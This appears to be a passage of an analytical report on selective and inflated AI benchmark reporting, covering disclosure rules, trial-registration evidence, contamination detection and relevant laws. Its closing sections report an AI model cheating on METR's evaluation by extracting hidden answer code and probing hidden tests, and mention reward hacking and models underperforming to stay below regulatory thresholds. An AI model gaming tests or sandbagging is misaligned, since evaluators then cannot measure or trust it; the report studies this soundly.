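A developer that publishes one score may have run the test once or fifty times. Milgrom found that when a buyer can't detect that a salesman is withholding information, the salesman reports only the most favourable facts. Likewise, a developer can publish its best run without readers noticing that it withheld the others, although they could see if it published nothing.

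On the earlier test, a strong developer scores 80% nine times in ten and a weak one does so twice in ten. Suppose half of all developers run it once, the other half run it ten times, and each publishes its best score. Readers who see 80% can be only 63% sure that the developer is strong. If they knew the number of attempts, they would be 82% sure about a score from a single run and 53% sure about the best of ten. Developers that ran the test once would therefore like to prove it. But an unverified claim of a single attempt won't convince readers, because a developer that made ten attempts can say the same.

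### What four disclosure rules leave hidden

The weakest rule requires a developer to publish some benchmark result for each model it releases. The developer must then report something, but can still pick the benchmark, the variant and the run. The rule is considerably stronger if it also names the benchmark and the version of the model, because readers then know which result should exist.

A duty to publish every result goes further in theory. If the developer complies, readers no longer have to guess why a result is missing. However, developers test models constantly during training, so the rule has to say whether a crashed run or a score from a half-trained model counts. A developer could call an embarrassing test a debugging run. The rule may also need exceptions. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed letting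 developers remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material and other parties' confidential information from outside evaluators' reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive material could still cover many bad results, since these often hurt a developer's business.

Where disclosure is costly, it may be enough to require developers to disclose only their bad results, since they already have a reason to publish good ones. In the model of *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure* (2021), the best rule is asymmetric and requires the disclosure of bad news.

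Advance registration requires the developer to announce the model version, the benchmark, the settings and which score will count as the main one before running the test. Readers then know that a result is coming, and the developer can't switch to a more flattering measure afterwards. But a developer that has the benchmark's questions and answers can run the test privately and register it once it knows the score. The sponsor of a large drug trial can hardly do this, because the trial takes years and many patients. Registration is therefore much more effective when the benchmark's questions are hidden.

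Finally, a rule can require developers to state the settings and number of attempts beside each score. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers also have commercial incentives to obscure these details, including which version of a model an evaluator tested, how many answers it generated, and how one was selected. Such a rule would have helped with the o3 and ARC-AGI-3 scores, where most of the confusion came from settings, but it would reveal nothing about benchmarks that the developer left out.

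| Rule | What readers gain | What a developer can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Publish any result | Complete silence becomes a breach | Other benchmarks, variants and runs, and the settings |
| Publish every result | The unfavourable scores that the developer admits to having | Private trials, tests it labels as something else, and the settings |
| Register tests in advance | Knowledge that a result should exist, and a fixed main score | Rehearsals before registration, and unregistered tests |
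| Disclose settings and attempts | A fairer reading of each published score | Unpublished benchmarks, and attempts that nobody can count |

None of the four reveals that a developer trained its model on the test questions, unless the rule also covers training data.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have the longest experience with advance registration. They enter a trial's plan in a public registry and name the primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. Without this commitment, they could measure many outcomes and emphasize the best result. A treatment that does nothing has about a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on at least one of 20 independent outcomes.

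*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that tested drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

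Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, up to half of the trials might have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate. This is the study's best evidence that registration mattered, because it shows what selective reporting could have produced from the same trials.

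The comparison over time is weaker evidence. The later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a shift from placebos to tougher comparison drugs, since 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They can't rule out better routine care, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, or the funder's closer involvement in running trials. They say their design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

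The trials also changed in what they measured, but this doesn't explain the fall. More than half of the early trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Among trials that measured deaths or events such as strokes and heart attacks, 7 of 14 early trials and 1 of 21 later ones found a benefit. A bigger problem for the registration explanation is that 18 of the later trials got their first funding before 2000, so some of them may have registered when they were already well under way.

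Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoid the problem of changing times, and they find much smaller differences:

| Trials | Favourable results if registered | Favourable results otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials, before and after 2000 | 8% | 57% |
| Trials in specialty journals | 64% | 89% |
| Anaesthesia trials presented at conferences | 67% | 73% |
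| Acupuncture trials | 58% | 51% |

The journal figures come from *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, and the 89% is based on only 35 unregistered trials. In *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*, the difference among 1,070 trials could easily be due to chance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found no significant difference among 169 acupuncture trials, and the small difference it did find was in the opposite of the expected direction. In the last two rows, "registered" means registered in advance, and the other column includes trials that registered late.

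These comparisons are also imperfect, because researchers choose whether to register. Careful teams may be more likely both to register and to test promising treatments, which would hide some of registration's effect. Together, the studies suggest that registration reduces selective reporting somewhat, and that the fall from 57% to 8% greatly overstates its effect.

Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) note in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* that leading medical journals have required advance registration since 2005, yet researchers still register many trials late or not at all. Only 21% of the anaesthesia trials were registered in advance. Registration doesn't guarantee publication either. Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009) report in *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* that most registered cancer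 trials remained unpublished. Readers can at least see from the registry that those results are missing.

### When a duty to publish discourages testing

A developer can comply with a duty to publish its evaluation results by not running evaluations. Guttman and Meng (2021), in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, extend Dye's model by letting the manager decide whether to acquire information. A manager who acquires it can still withhold bad news, and this option is more valuable for riskier projects. A duty to publish removes the option, and so removes part of the reason to acquire the information.

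In the Dye example, readers estimate an untested developer's score at 31. If the developer tests, it can publish any score above 31 and hide anything lower, which raises readers' average estimate to about 55. Testing is therefore worth about 24 points to a developer that doesn't know how it would score.

If every developer must publish every result, and readers trust that they all comply, readers can infer only that a silent developer hasn't run the test, so they estimate its score at 50. Developers that do test also receive an estimate of 50 on average, so a developer won't run the test if it has to pay anything for it. If every developer has to pay, readers go from seeing 55 scores in every 100 to seeing none.

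Real developers usually have some idea how they will score, which weakens this result. Those that expect a high score will still test, so readers will become suspicious of untested models, and unravelling begins again. If developers can predict their scores well, a test that costs the equivalent of 10 points deters only those that expect less than 20, as in the earlier example with a publishing cost. The duty does the most damage when a test is expensive and its outcome is hard to predict, which is probably truer of a search for dangerous behaviour than of a mathematics benchmark.

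Health care provides some evidence of a similar response. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* reports that public "report cards" on hospitals and doctors influenced patients' choices but also led to risk selection, in which providers favour patients who are likely to do well. The evidence on AI developers is thinner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside evaluators if the findings stay confidential, but presents this as a judgement rather than a measured effect.

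A developer can also choose a test that reveals less. Suppose a model's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the developer doesn't yet know it, and a buyer will take the model only if the buyer's estimate of the score is 60 or more. A test that reports the exact score gives the developer a 40% chance of a sale. A test that reports only whether the score is above 20 raises that chance to 80%, because 80% of models pass and those that pass average 60. The developer can publish the result whether the model passes or fails, and still sell a model whose exact score would have been 25.

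A rule can prevent both responses by naming the test and requiring every released model to take it. Developers then can't appear not to have tested their models or substitute an easier test. But developers who know which test is required can train for it, so the evaluator would have to keep the questions hidden and change the kinds of task the test covers.

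## Can false or selective reports be detected and punished?

A penalty deters inflated scores only if developers expect to be caught often enough. The available tests can detect when training data is heavily contaminated with benchmark questions, but they often miss mild contamination and sometimes flag models that never saw the questions. Current AI laws punish some false statements about safety, while benchmark claims in advertising fall mostly under older consumer protection and securities laws.

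### When a penalty is large enough

A developer that weighs only costs and benefits will not inflate its score if

$$G < qF + C.$$

Here *G* is the developer's gain from the inflated score, *q* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty (including any lost reputation), and *C* is the direct cost of inflating the score.

In the earlier example, where each added point cost more than the last, a developer profited most by adding 10 points, which earned $10 million and cost $5 million. With a 20% chance of detection, a penalty must exceed $25 million for its expected cost to outweigh that $5 million profit.

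Exposure may also cancel the gain, if readers correct their estimate before they act on it. The developer then inflates a little less, and a smaller penalty deters it:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer keeps its gain | Penalty needed if exposure cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | $90 million |
| 20% | $25 million | $16 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $2.5 million |

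False accusations weaken deterrence because honest developers can be punished too. Suppose a test flags 20% of developers that inflate their scores and 5% of those that don't. Inflating then raises the risk of punishment by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty in the middle column has to rise from $25 million to about $33 million. At that penalty, each honest developer loses an average of $1.7 million to false accusations.

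### The contamination game

The chance of detection usually depends on how much a developer cheats. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, the report on a family of French-English language models, include this in a small game about training on benchmark data. Each developer chooses a contamination level *c*, from 0 for none to 1 for training on nothing else, and receives

$$u = m(c-\bar c) - \alpha c - \beta p(c) - \gamma.$$

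The first term is the gain from scoring better than rivals, whose average contamination is *c̄*. The second is the harm to the model's general ability. The third is the penalty β times the probability of detection *p*(*c*), and γ is a fixed cost that only contaminating developers pay. (The letters *m*, α, β and γ have different meanings here from those in earlier sections.)

If *m* is no larger than α, nobody contaminates. If *m* is larger, a developer raises *c* until the extra risk of punishment offsets the extra gain, and contaminates if the resulting profit covers the fixed cost. Rivals' choices affect its payoff but not its best level of *c*.

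Suppose *m* is $8 million, α is $2 million, β is $10 million, γ is $0.5 million and the chance of detection is *c*². A developer then does best by setting *c* to 0.3, which carries a 9% risk of detection and earns it $0.4 million more than abstaining. Every developer therefore chooses 0.3, so none gains on its rivals and each ends up $2 million worse off than if all had abstained.

In this example, a penalty above $18 million would stop contamination. Without the fixed cost, no penalty would stop it completely, because very small amounts would almost never be detected. Detecting mild contamination is therefore very important, but Godey and colleagues know of no method that does so with high confidence.

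The paper assumes every component of the game and measures none of them. Its view that the gain from contamination currently exceeds the direct cost is a judgement about the field. The paper also assumes that the risk of detection rises with the level of contamination, *c*, but it doesn't state that the risk must rise at an increasing rate. Without that assumption, its condition for the most profitable level of contamination may identify the least profitable level instead.

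Their training experiments partly support the game's assumptions. When they deliberately continued training on test sets, their models reached competitive scores, and the models' writing got only moderately worse. But even when test sets made up 75% of the training mix, the models beat other open models by only a modest margin, so the gain probably flattens out instead of rising steadily as the game assumes.

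The team itself decided not to remove benchmark questions from its ordinary training data, because it would be comparing its models with others whose developers had not made extensive efforts to do so.

Benchmark questions sometimes end up in training data unintentionally. Godey and colleagues planted 35 benchmark questions among about 100,000 web documents and ran four filters that developers use to select high-quality text. One filter ranked every planted MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of documents. A developer that kept only that top 5% would make leaked questions like these about 20 times more common in its training data. An investigator who found them there could not infer that the developer had added them deliberately.

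### What a rerun can reveal

An independent rerun is the most direct check on a false score, but readers seldom have one. *Evaluation Cards* assembled about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found third-party evaluations in only eight. Twenty-two of the 40 reports copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other documents, so comparisons within a report may mix test conditions.

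*Evaluation Cards* found that when several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Differences in evaluation settings explained much larger gaps on ARC-AGI-3, so treating every gap above 5% as evidence of misreporting would probably lead to false accusations against many honest developers.

A rerun under the developer's own settings would distinguish between the two explanations, but *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of results were missing at least one basic setting. Where a developer and a third party both reported on the same thing, the third parties supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

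A rerun also can't detect memorised answers or selection among private variants, because both raise the score again on the same questions.

### Fresh versions of old questions

If a model has memorised a benchmark, it should do worse on new questions that need the same reasoning. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of such questions. A language model turns each original problem into a template, a program that fills in new values, and a second program that calculates the answer. The programs must reproduce the original answer before the evaluator uses them on new values. Experts accepted all 209 new variants they checked from three competition-level sets.

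When 16 models were tested on new versions of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024, their average accuracy fell from 84.46% to 70.25%, and every model did worse. The new versions might have been harder, so Cheng and colleagues ran the same process on two other benchmarks. Average scores hardly changed on GSM8K, an easy and widely known benchmark, or on Beyond-AIME, a hard one that is less widely circulated. On AIME 2025, which had been in circulation for less time than AIME 2024, the drop was about half as large.

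This pattern is good evidence that familiarity raised the original scores. The controls don't completely rule out that the altered problems are harder, since an original AIME problem may have convenient numbers that a random replacement lacks. The 14-point average also can't be used to identify which developers, if any, did something wrong. The problems may have entered all 16 models' training data from the web, and a single model's result on 30 problems is noisy.

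Small changes to programming tasks have a similar effect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 familiar tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This comparison had no control like Beyond-AIME, so some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder.

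### Tests for memorised questions

An investigator can also look for signs that a model was trained on the benchmark questions. In one common test, the model receives the beginning of a problem and tries to complete it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test produces false positives. The study tested seven open-weight models on the openings of 60 recent AIME problems, most of which the models could not have seen in training.

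When the models received 40% or 60% of each problem, none reproduced the rest exactly. When they received 80%, they did so in 8.6% of cases. The rate was still 6.2% for the 2026 problems, which were newer than every model. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n," which a model can guess. A test that also accepts similar wording flagged 2.1% of cases at 60% and 13.1% at 80%.

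The test can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete, word for word, 54.6% of the questions in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. DeepSeek built one of its R1-Distill models on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Anand found almost no sign of specific recall in the R1-Distill model. Further training may have removed the ability to recite the questions while leaving some of the benefit to the score. That would make the clean result a false negative, though Anand doesn't claim to have proved this.

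Other tests use statistical patterns across a whole benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of these tests on 25 models. Of the 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct, and some of the rest were inconclusive rather than wrong.

The most successful method, LLM Dataset Inference, checks whether the suspect questions are more predictable to a model than similar ones it has not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 controlled trials. But it falsely indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, had trained on the practice questions of both MMLU and another benchmark, DROP, for a total of six false positives. The practice questions probably differed in style or difficulty from the test questions used for comparison.

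A second method, CoDeC, checks whether showing a model examples from a benchmark makes it less confident about the benchmark's other questions. It flagged all 32 sets in the controlled trials, although the models had trained on only half of them. The third, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, generates its own comparison text. It was right 12 times out of 32, and 23 times when it had much more text to learn from.

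A clean result may mean only that the test had little chance of finding anything. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how this chance depends on the number of questions *n*, the share *s* that the model has seen, and the strength of the signal *e*. The signal is the average difference between seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If investigators accept a 5% risk of accusing a clean model and want an 80% chance of catching a contaminated one, the smallest share they can detect is about

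$$s \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{n}}.$$

With a signal of half a standard deviation, a 500-question benchmark needs about 22% of its questions to have leaked. A 30-question one needs about 91%. The same approximation gives the chance of an accusation at other levels for the 500-question benchmark:

| Share of questions that the model has seen | Chance that the test accuses it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
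| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 72% |

These figures are rough. When Shihab and colleagues used the formula to plan audits with small samples, the plans failed in all nine cases that had passed their validity checks, so they had to simulate the actual test instead. The table still shows why the contamination game is hard to stop. A developer whose model has seen 5% of the questions raises its risk of accusation by only nine percentage points.

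The most convincing evidence comes from models that reproduce test questions that were not in their prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four base models, which have had no training as assistants, keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. It counted a leak only if the model then wrote out another complete test question with its options or context and its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval and even copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9.1%.

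Giving no credit for leaked questions cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last of the four models. This adjustment is deliberately severe, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. Exact matches can also wrongly suggest a leak. Between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande appeared leaked for each of the four models, but its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one from the other.

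### Why stricter audits can produce weaker tests

Better detection helps readers when someone else has designed the test, but *Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) shows that it can hurt them when the party under scrutiny designs it. In the paper's model, that party wants approval, chooses how demanding the test will be, sees the result privately and can pay to falsify it. An audit reveals the true result with some probability.

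Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being strong, and a buyer will accept it only if that chance is at least 50%. If audits always reveal the true result, the developer has no reason to lie. Instead, it chooses a test that all strong models and three in seven weak ones pass. Of 100 models, 30 strong and 30 weak ones pass, so the buyer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a model that passes. The buyer therefore gains nothing from the test, even though every report is true.

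Now suppose audits succeed only 60% of the time, and a developer with a failing result has a three in seven chance of being able to falsify it at almost no cost. With the same easy test, the buyer would reject nearly every pass that an audit had not confirmed, because too many would come from weak models. The developer would win approval about 36% of the time. With a test that no weak model can pass without falsification, half of the unconfirmed passes would still come from strong models, so the buyer would accept unconfirmed passes and the developer would win approval 42% of the time. The developer therefore chooses the accurate test, and the buyer gets 60% of the benefit of perfect information, compared with nothing under perfect audits.

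The developer in this model doesn't know the quality of its product when it designs the test, whereas an AI developer usually has a good idea of how well its system performs. The argument also doesn't apply to a standard benchmark whose questions the developer can't change, but it is more relevant to safety evaluations that developers design themselves. An authority that audits those reports strictly should also specify the tests, because developers may otherwise report honestly on tests that reveal little.

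Alonso and Câmara find that it helps to have different people design a test and report its result, even if both want approval equally. A designer who also reports the result chooses an easier test, partly to avoid having to falsify bad results later. A separate designer doesn't have that reason to make the test easier, because someone else would do the falsifying.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

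An outside evaluator, too, is deterred from hiding an unfavourable result only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose reporting the result would lose the evaluator $2 million in future work from the developer, while hiding it carries a 10% risk of reputational damage worth $15 million. The expected loss from hiding the result is $1.5 million, so the evaluator gains by hiding it. An unpaid evaluator that studies unreleased models can face the same pressure, because it would have little to publish if developers stopped providing them.

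Pollution audits provide some of the best evidence on false reporting. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the source of payment. AI evaluators differ from factory auditors, but a similar scheme could assign them at random and pay them from a common fund.

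Some of the research on detection also comes from developers. Anand works at Meta and tested other developers' models. Cheng did the work on VeRA at ByteDance, whose Seed models were among the 16. Both papers describe their methods in detail, so outsiders can check them.

### What AI laws require

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require some disclosure of evaluations. They focus on safety, and much of the information goes to officials rather than the public.

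| Rule | What developers must disclose | Penalty for false statements | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation results, in technical documentation that the authorities can request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission's AI Office, which can evaluate models itself | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
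| EU Code of Practice | A safety report to the AI Office on each of the most capable models | None of its own | The AI Office and, in many cases, outside evaluators | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role | Up to $1 million per violation | The state attorney general | In effect since January 2026 |
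| New York's RAISE Act | Safety information broadly similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | The state attorney general and a new state office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Nothing by law | None | An external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

The EU AI Act allows fines for developers who give the authorities misleading information. These fines could cover a false benchmark score in the technical documentation, but the Act has no specific penalty for the same score in a launch announcement. The code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the Act, deals with severe risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons.

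SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to summarise their risk assessments. A developer could break this law by falsely reporting a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, but probably not by inflating its score in mathematics.

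Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, inflating the score brought a profit of $5 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation would not deter this even if detection were certain, unless the developer also lost customers or reputation. A fine of 3% of a $20 billion turnover would be $600 million, which would deter it with a detection chance of about 1%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the detection chance would need to be higher in practice.

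SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. Employees can know things that no outside test reveals, such as how many variants the developer tried or whether it deliberately left benchmark questions in the training data.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors under a White House accord, the Associated Press reported in September 2026. The accord relies on the companies' own promises, which nobody can enforce in court.

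### Advertising and securities law

General law can cover marketing claims that these rules leave out. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, including performance claims made without adequate evidence. In 2025, it accused the company Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general content. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. A false benchmark score could be deceptive for the same reason, if it mattered to customers.

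US securities law forbids materially false statements to investors, including statements by private companies that sell shares. In 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of telling investors that AI completed most purchases when human workers were completing them. In a fraud case like this, unlike a deceptive advertising case, the authorities must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

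Selective reports are harder to punish than false ones. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, but can sue over half-truths. By that reasoning, a developer that never mentions a benchmark is fairly safe from such suits, but one that presents the best of ten runs as its model's normal performance is at more risk, because leaving out the other runs makes the published figure misleading.

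Neither the Workado nor the Nate case involved a benchmark score for a general-purpose language model. A developer accused of misreporting such a score could argue that it was accurate under the settings the developer used, or that customers didn't rely on it. Publishing the settings and the number of runs would make the first argument easier to test and help an honest developer defend itself.

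## How well do these models fit automated benchmarks?

Economists built most of these models with company accounts, job applicants or product approvals in mind. A benchmark, by contrast, is a computer program that a developer can often run on its own machines as many times as it likes. Some of the models' conclusions still hold for benchmarks, but others depend on a premise that benchmarks don't meet.

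### Gaming can be nearly free

In Frankel and Kartik's model, readers learn less from a score when gaming gets easier. If gaming became ten times easier in the running example, so that *m* rose from 1 to 10, the equilibrium weight would fall from 0.682 to 0.2. Readers' typical mistake would rise from 5.6 points to 8.9, only slightly better than the 10 points if they ignored the score.

Rerunning an automated test and publishing the best result costs very little, but the gains shrink quickly. In the earlier example with fresh noise, the best of 100 attempts gained 6.7 points, and by the same calculation the best of 1,000 gains only about 8.7. Each extra point takes far more runs than the last, which matches the models' assumption, although the first few points cost almost nothing. Those points mislead readers only if some developers gain them this way and others don't.

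Si and Zhou's model fits benchmarks less well when developers train on leaked answers. It assumes that better developers need less effort to reach a high score, and that the score depends only on preparation and luck. On a real benchmark, a good AI model scores well without preparation, and a weak developer can train on leaked answers about as easily as a strong one. Si and Zhou's warning about very precise tests applies better to preparation that is easier for able developers, such as adapting a model to an unfamiliar format.

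*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty of gaming a benchmark by the number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model in first place. It uses the real scores of 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, and assumes that training on a task makes a model the best at that task and changes nothing else. The median model needed 13 tasks when models were ranked by average score and 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. An evaluator can therefore make a leaderboard harder to manipulate by changing how task results are combined.

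The number of tasks is a poor guide to what a developer would spend, though, because a developer that has all 24 public test sets can add them to its training data together. Needing more tasks may deter it mainly by raising the risk of detection, which Gordienko and colleagues also mention.

Some evaluations are expensive to run. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) discusses open-ended tasks in which a person may have to step in, for instance to solve a CAPTCHA for the AI. Nobody can feasibly repeat such a test hundreds of times, which protects it against developers who want to publish their luckiest run, but independent reruns are expensive too.

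### One number for many abilities

Most of the models describe quality with a single number and assume that gaming leaves it unchanged. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to mathematics and programming, and extra training raises an AI system's programming result by 10 points, which raises its overall score by 5. A software firm that needs only programming gets the full 10-point improvement, while a law firm that needs neither skill gets none, so no single deduction or weight would correct the score for both.

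Preparing for a test can also make a model worse. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* gives the example of a model that always guesses on multiple-choice medical questions. Guessing raises its accuracy on the test but is harmful in a system that helps doctors make decisions.

The figures for wasted spending are therefore unreliable for AI. They overstate the waste when test-specific training teaches something useful and understate it when the training does damage. The feedback between how much weight readers give scores and how much developers game them is more robust, since it requires only that developers do more of what readers reward.

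### Contamination that nobody chose

A developer that doesn't know its training data contains the test questions can't adjust this contamination when readers change how much weight they give the score. Suppose accidental contamination inflates scores in the running example by an amount that has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to quality or gaming ability. For readers, this is the same as added noise with a variance of 0.5, so their equilibrium weight is again 0.554 and their mean squared error is 0.446.

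Readers who could commit to a lower weight would now choose 0.5, which would reduce their error by 2%, to 0.4375. The reduction was 9% when all the inflation was deliberate. Accidental contamination therefore weakens the case for a lower weight, as it does for penalties, but strengthens the case for measures that work whatever the developer's motives, such as fresh questions.

Nobody knows what variance to use in this calculation for a real benchmark. Gordienko and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly verify how far a test has leaked, because the leading developers keep their training data private.

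### Tests that wear out

An equilibrium takes time to reach. In the running example, readers' weight on the score was still swinging after four revisions. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, calculated from Epoch AI's records that the median leading developer improves its best score on a benchmark every 2.5 to 3.3 months. If readers revised their weight at each improvement, a benchmark that stayed useful for a year would go through only about four revisions, and evaluators would replace it before the weight had settled. Readers may also need longer than three months to find out how good a model was. The equilibrium figure therefore describes a long-lived measure, such as company profit, better than it describes most AI benchmarks.

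One-shot models also leave out reputation. Customers may distrust the next score from a developer caught inflating one, so these models probably overstate how much an established company will game benchmarks. Reputation restrains developers less when benchmarks are short-lived, because customers may not learn of the inflation until after they have signed contracts and moved on to a newer test.

### Readers and evaluators with different aims

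In Dave and colleagues' account, investors fund high scorers, customers combine published scores with their own experience, and regulators rely on public results and reported incidents because they can't observe a model's true ability. These different uses make it hard to choose how much noise to add. Noise that helps a regulator make a yes-or-no decision can harm a customer who needs an accurate estimate. Regulatory thresholds can also reward low scores, and *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) treats this as a reason for an AI model itself to underperform.

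Arguments for noise, hidden tasks or equal preparation usually assume that the evaluator wants accurate scores. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Strategic Evaluation: Subjects, Evaluators, and Society*. In their framework, society wants to identify people with some desirable property and leaves the testing to an evaluator with its own aims. They ask separately whether a candidate passes, whether passing serves the evaluator, and whether it serves society.

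Grade inflation is one of their examples. In a study of 200 American colleges and universities, A grades rose from 15% of all letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, and universities benefit when graduates find jobs and alumni give money, so neither has much reason to object. But employers learn less from each grade. A company that runs a leaderboard could be in a similar position if it sells services to the developers it ranks or attracts attention whenever a model breaks a record.

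Laufer and colleagues also discuss the running track at the Tokyo Olympics, which the organisers designed to help athletes run faster. The sport's governing body limits how springy a track may be, but benchmark organisers face no comparable limit unless an outsider sets rules for prompts, attempts and scoring. The framework helps identify such conflicts, but it doesn't predict how often evaluators give in to them.

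### When the AI model games the test

All the models so far assume that the developer games the test. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported a case in which the AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gamed it instead. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

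METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

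| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these three estimates robust. Counting cheating as success puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Readers can't subtract the inflation, because nobody knows what an honest attempt would have scored.

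METR published all three figures, so readers could see how much the result depended on its scoring rule. It also relied on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its best rivals.

However, METR was not fully independent. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The same condition applied to METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI allowed METR to publish an awkward result in this case, but that doesn't guarantee it would always do so.

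METR describes the cheating as the model's behaviour and doesn't accuse OpenAI of encouraging it. Such behaviour can arise during reinforcement learning, an increasingly common training method that rewards a model for successful results. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that models may learn to collect the reward through unintended shortcuts, a problem known as reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines specification gaming as actions that score highly but that neither the developers nor the users intended. In one of its tests, a customer-service model has to send each customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measure whether it leaves the link out more often when the customer is angry.

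### Models in which the AI is a player

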